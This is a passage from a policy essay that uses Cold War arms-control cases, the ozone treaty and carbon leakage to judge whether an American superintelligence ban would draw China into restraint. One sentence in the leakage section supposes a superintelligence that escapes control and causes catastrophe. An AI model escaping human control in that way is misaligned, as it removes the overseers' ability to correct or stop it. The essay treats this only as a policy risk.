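An American ban on superintelligence might create similar support for a treaty. Once OpenAI and Anthropic were bound at home, they would have reason to want their Chinese competitors bound as well. Before such a law passed, though, they would have just as much reason to lobby against it. DuPont's position also differed from theirs because it had a substitute to sell. The ozone case partly supports critics of an early ban, since the United States banned only the easiest use by itself and left the harder ones to a treaty that bound its competitors.

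### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain did not stop. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to start one. President Dwight Eisenhower was angry and went ahead with the American tests, adding more in case a halt followed. In August he offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests before that date, and the Soviet Union carried out two more after it, which Eisenhower chose to overlook.

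The halt then lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspections. Eisenhower let the formal commitment lapse at the end of 1959 but promised to give notice before any new test, while American laboratories kept working on weapons (Eisenhower, *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). Talks on a permanent ban stalled over how to catch cheating (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA). Experts had concluded in 1958 that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect 90% of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. A few months later, data from the last American tests suggested that the real threshold was nearer 20 kilotons. The Americans demanded more inspections, which Moscow saw as spying.

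The alarming data later proved wrong, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). By then the two sides were mainly interested in avoiding blame for the failure of the talks. Nikita Khrushchev would accept only three inspections a year when he met John F. Kennedy in June 1961, and the two governments were heading for a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States resumed two weeks later with underground tests that produced little useful data because the laboratories had prepared them in a hurry.

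Kennedy tried again in June 1963, with an approach similar to Osgood's. In a speech calling for better relations, he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev praised the speech, and eight weeks later the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Agreement was possible where wider talks had failed because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, and because both could go on testing underground, which also let the arms race continue. Kennedy had hoped the treaty would restrain China, but China refused to sign and exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

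### Gorbachev's unanswered halt

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. One version of the announcement suggested that the Soviet Union would stop regardless of what the Americans did, and another that the halt depended on other nuclear powers accepting it (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*). Gorbachev then extended the halt several times, and wrote to Reagan in December 1985 offering to let American inspectors resolve questions about cheating, Time reported. In 1986 Soviet officials allowed American scientists to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site.

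The Reagan administration refused to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. It said compliance would be hard to check, but it also wanted to continue tests for its planned missile defence system, and a spokesman said a halt was not in American security interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986). The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after almost 19 months in which the United States had carried out more than 20 tests.

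Gorbachev had done most of what Osgood recommended. But Osgood's method depends on the rival wanting the race to end, and Reagan's officials thought they needed to test. Inspections offered in good faith can't persuade a government that sees value in what it would be giving up. The testing halt may have helped improve relations before the two countries agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles in December 1987, but so much else was changing in Moscow that nobody can isolate its effect.

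### The cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He telephoned Gorbachev that day to tell him in advance. Eight days later Gorbachev called back with cuts that matched the American ones and in some cases went further. Experts call the exchange the "most spontaneous and dramatic reversal" of the arms race, according to the History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016).

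Both sides made these cuts without a treaty or inspections, and both had good reasons to. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had dissolved, so the American weapons in Europe had lost most of their purpose. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and leaders in both capitals worried about who would control its warheads. Each country kept thousands of long-range weapons. The cuts largely lasted, although American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its share. Russia still has far more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States.

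Bush's weapons cuts are the best example of rapid reciprocity, but also the most misleading one to apply to an AI ban, because both sides had come to see those weapons as a burden. An equivalent today would be an American offer to scrap AI systems that generals in both countries already distrusted.

### The testing halt that China joined late

Russia, the United States and France had all stopped nuclear tests by late 1992. The United States carried out its last test on 23 September of that year, Congress imposed a nine-month halt, and President Bill Clinton extended it in 1993. China did not join them and carried out seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996. France resumed testing for a few months in 1995 and 1996. China declared its own halt after its test of 29 July 1996, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September that year.

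Supporters of going first can point out that China eventually stopped testing, even though the treaty is still not in force. International pressure on China for testing after others had stopped probably played a part. But China also seems to have stopped once it had much of what it wanted. Although it had carried out only 45 tests, against more than 1,000 American ones, Western analysts think its last series helped it develop smaller, more modern warheads.

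Waiting four years did little harm to the United States, which had a large arsenal and extensive test data, and could use computer simulations to maintain its weapons. The same pattern would be far more dangerous in AI, because if China followed an American ban only after it had caught up and finished the systems it wanted, one of those systems might be the superintelligence that the ban was meant to prevent.

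### Leakage

Climate policy shows how restraint in one country can increase the restricted activity elsewhere. When a country taxes carbon, its steel and cement become more expensive, so some production moves to countries without a tax. The country also burns less coal, oil and gas, which lowers world prices and encourages other countries to burn more. Economists call this leakage and measure it by dividing the increase in emissions abroad by the reduction at home. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 12, leakage is 12% and global emissions fall by 88 tonnes.

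In 2012 Christoph Böhringer and colleagues compared twelve economic models of a climate policy adopted only by rich countries. Leakage, the share of those countries' emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere, ranged from 5% to 19% and averaged 12%. The average fell to about 8% when the countries also taxed the carbon in their imports. In these models, leakage weakened the policy but did not come close to cancelling it. The Montreal Protocol similarly reduced leakage by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

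An American AI ban would leak in similar ways. Researchers would move abroad, and the chips that American laboratories stopped buying would become cheaper for everyone else. The ban might also slow Chinese laboratories that learn from American models, which would counteract the leakage, much as a clean technology that spreads abroad reduces emissions there too.

The climate figures are a poor guide to the harm from AI projects moving abroad, however. Every tonne of carbon adds a little damage, so a policy with 12% leakage keeps most of its benefit. A single superintelligence that escaped control could cause all of the damage, so a ban might only delay the catastrophe if one project moved abroad and succeeded. Leakage would need to be close to zero, or the delay long enough to be useful.

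### What the successful cases had in common

McDonnell compared three Cold War attempts at nuclear cooperation and found that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects to gain an advantage, when leaders think about the long term, and when cheating is hard to hide. The wider set of cases suggests five conditions a government could check before it restrains itself first.

| Case | Cost of stopping | Military value | Substitute | Could rivals check? | Could the country resume? | Result |
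|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Low to Americans, high to some Soviet officials | Nuclear weapons | No | Yes, slowly | Treaty in under 2.5 years, which the Soviet Union broke |
| CFC aerosols, 1978 | Low | None | Other propellants | Mostly | Yes | Treaty in 9 years, which held |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Moderate | High | Laboratory work | Large tests only | Yes | Halt lasted almost 3 years |
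| Soviet tests, 1985 | Moderate | High | Laboratory work | Mostly | Yes | United States refused |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low | Low to both sides by then | Long-range weapons | Hardly | Yes, slowly | Matched in 8 days, mostly held |
| Nuclear tests, 1992 | Low for the United States | Moderate | Simulation and old data | Mostly | Yes | China joined after 4 years |

Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and the list probably makes going first look more effective than it is, because governments do it mainly when they lose little by stopping. Still, the contrast between 1969 and 1991 suggests that the rival's view of the weapons' military value matters more than the first mover's. In both cases the first mover gave up weapons it considered almost useless, and neither exchange included inspections. The other side followed in 1991, when it also thought the weapons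 were a burden, but not in 1969, when influential people there wanted more of them.

### How superintelligence rates

*Cost of stopping.* Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI would say that banning only the finished system costs almost nothing, while ITIF would say it costs a great deal. If a ban also covers precursors, as the Sanders-Casar bill does, superintelligence compares badly on cost with the six historical cases, because none of them involved giving up a technology of comparable commercial value.

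Opponents of a ban would give superintelligence the highest possible rating for military value. Advocates would rate it below biological weapons, which at least leave their owner in charge. The Chinese leadership's opinion matters more than either for getting China to follow. Xi Jinping's calls for human control of AI are encouraging, but the Soviet Union also condemned biological weapons in public while developing them in secret. The military value of superintelligence's precursors is easier to rate because armies already use AI, and it is likely high.

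The availability of a substitute is probably the condition that most helps the advocates' case. Max Tegmark's "tool AI" might replace superintelligence much as other propellants replaced CFCs in spray cans, and companies that sold such tools would have a commercial interest in a worldwide ban. Opponents would reply that narrow tools cannot replace a system that does all of a country's research faster than its rivals can. Underground nuclear tests after 1963 also show that a substitute can preserve the danger. If companies could keep improving tools that write their own successors, those tools would lead to superintelligence.

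An AI ban is more like a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests than like the Biological Weapons Convention, because large data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories. But as algorithms improve, AI projects will need fewer chips and become easier to hide, as small underground nuclear tests were. Advocates would say verification is good enough if governments start soon, while opponents would point out that a domestic law gives no country the right to inspect China. In 1959, confidence in a system for monitoring nuclear tests fell within months because of data that turned out to be wrong, so even a sound system needs a margin for error that both sides accept in advance.

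A temporary pause preserves the option to resume well for the first few months, but a permanent ban makes resuming much harder. Congress could repeal a ban, but laboratories would have to rehire their researchers and rebuild their clusters, and the American nuclear tests of September 1961 show how poor a hurried restart can be. Resuming would also not help a country whose rival had already built a superintelligence. Governments that could resume may still choose not to. In 2011 Germany ordered a three-month halt at its oldest nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and within months it had decided to close every reactor in the country. Campaigners who think superintelligence can never be safe would welcome a pause that became permanent. Those who want a pause as a bargaining offer to China would need a law with a fixed end date and laboratories kept ready to restart.
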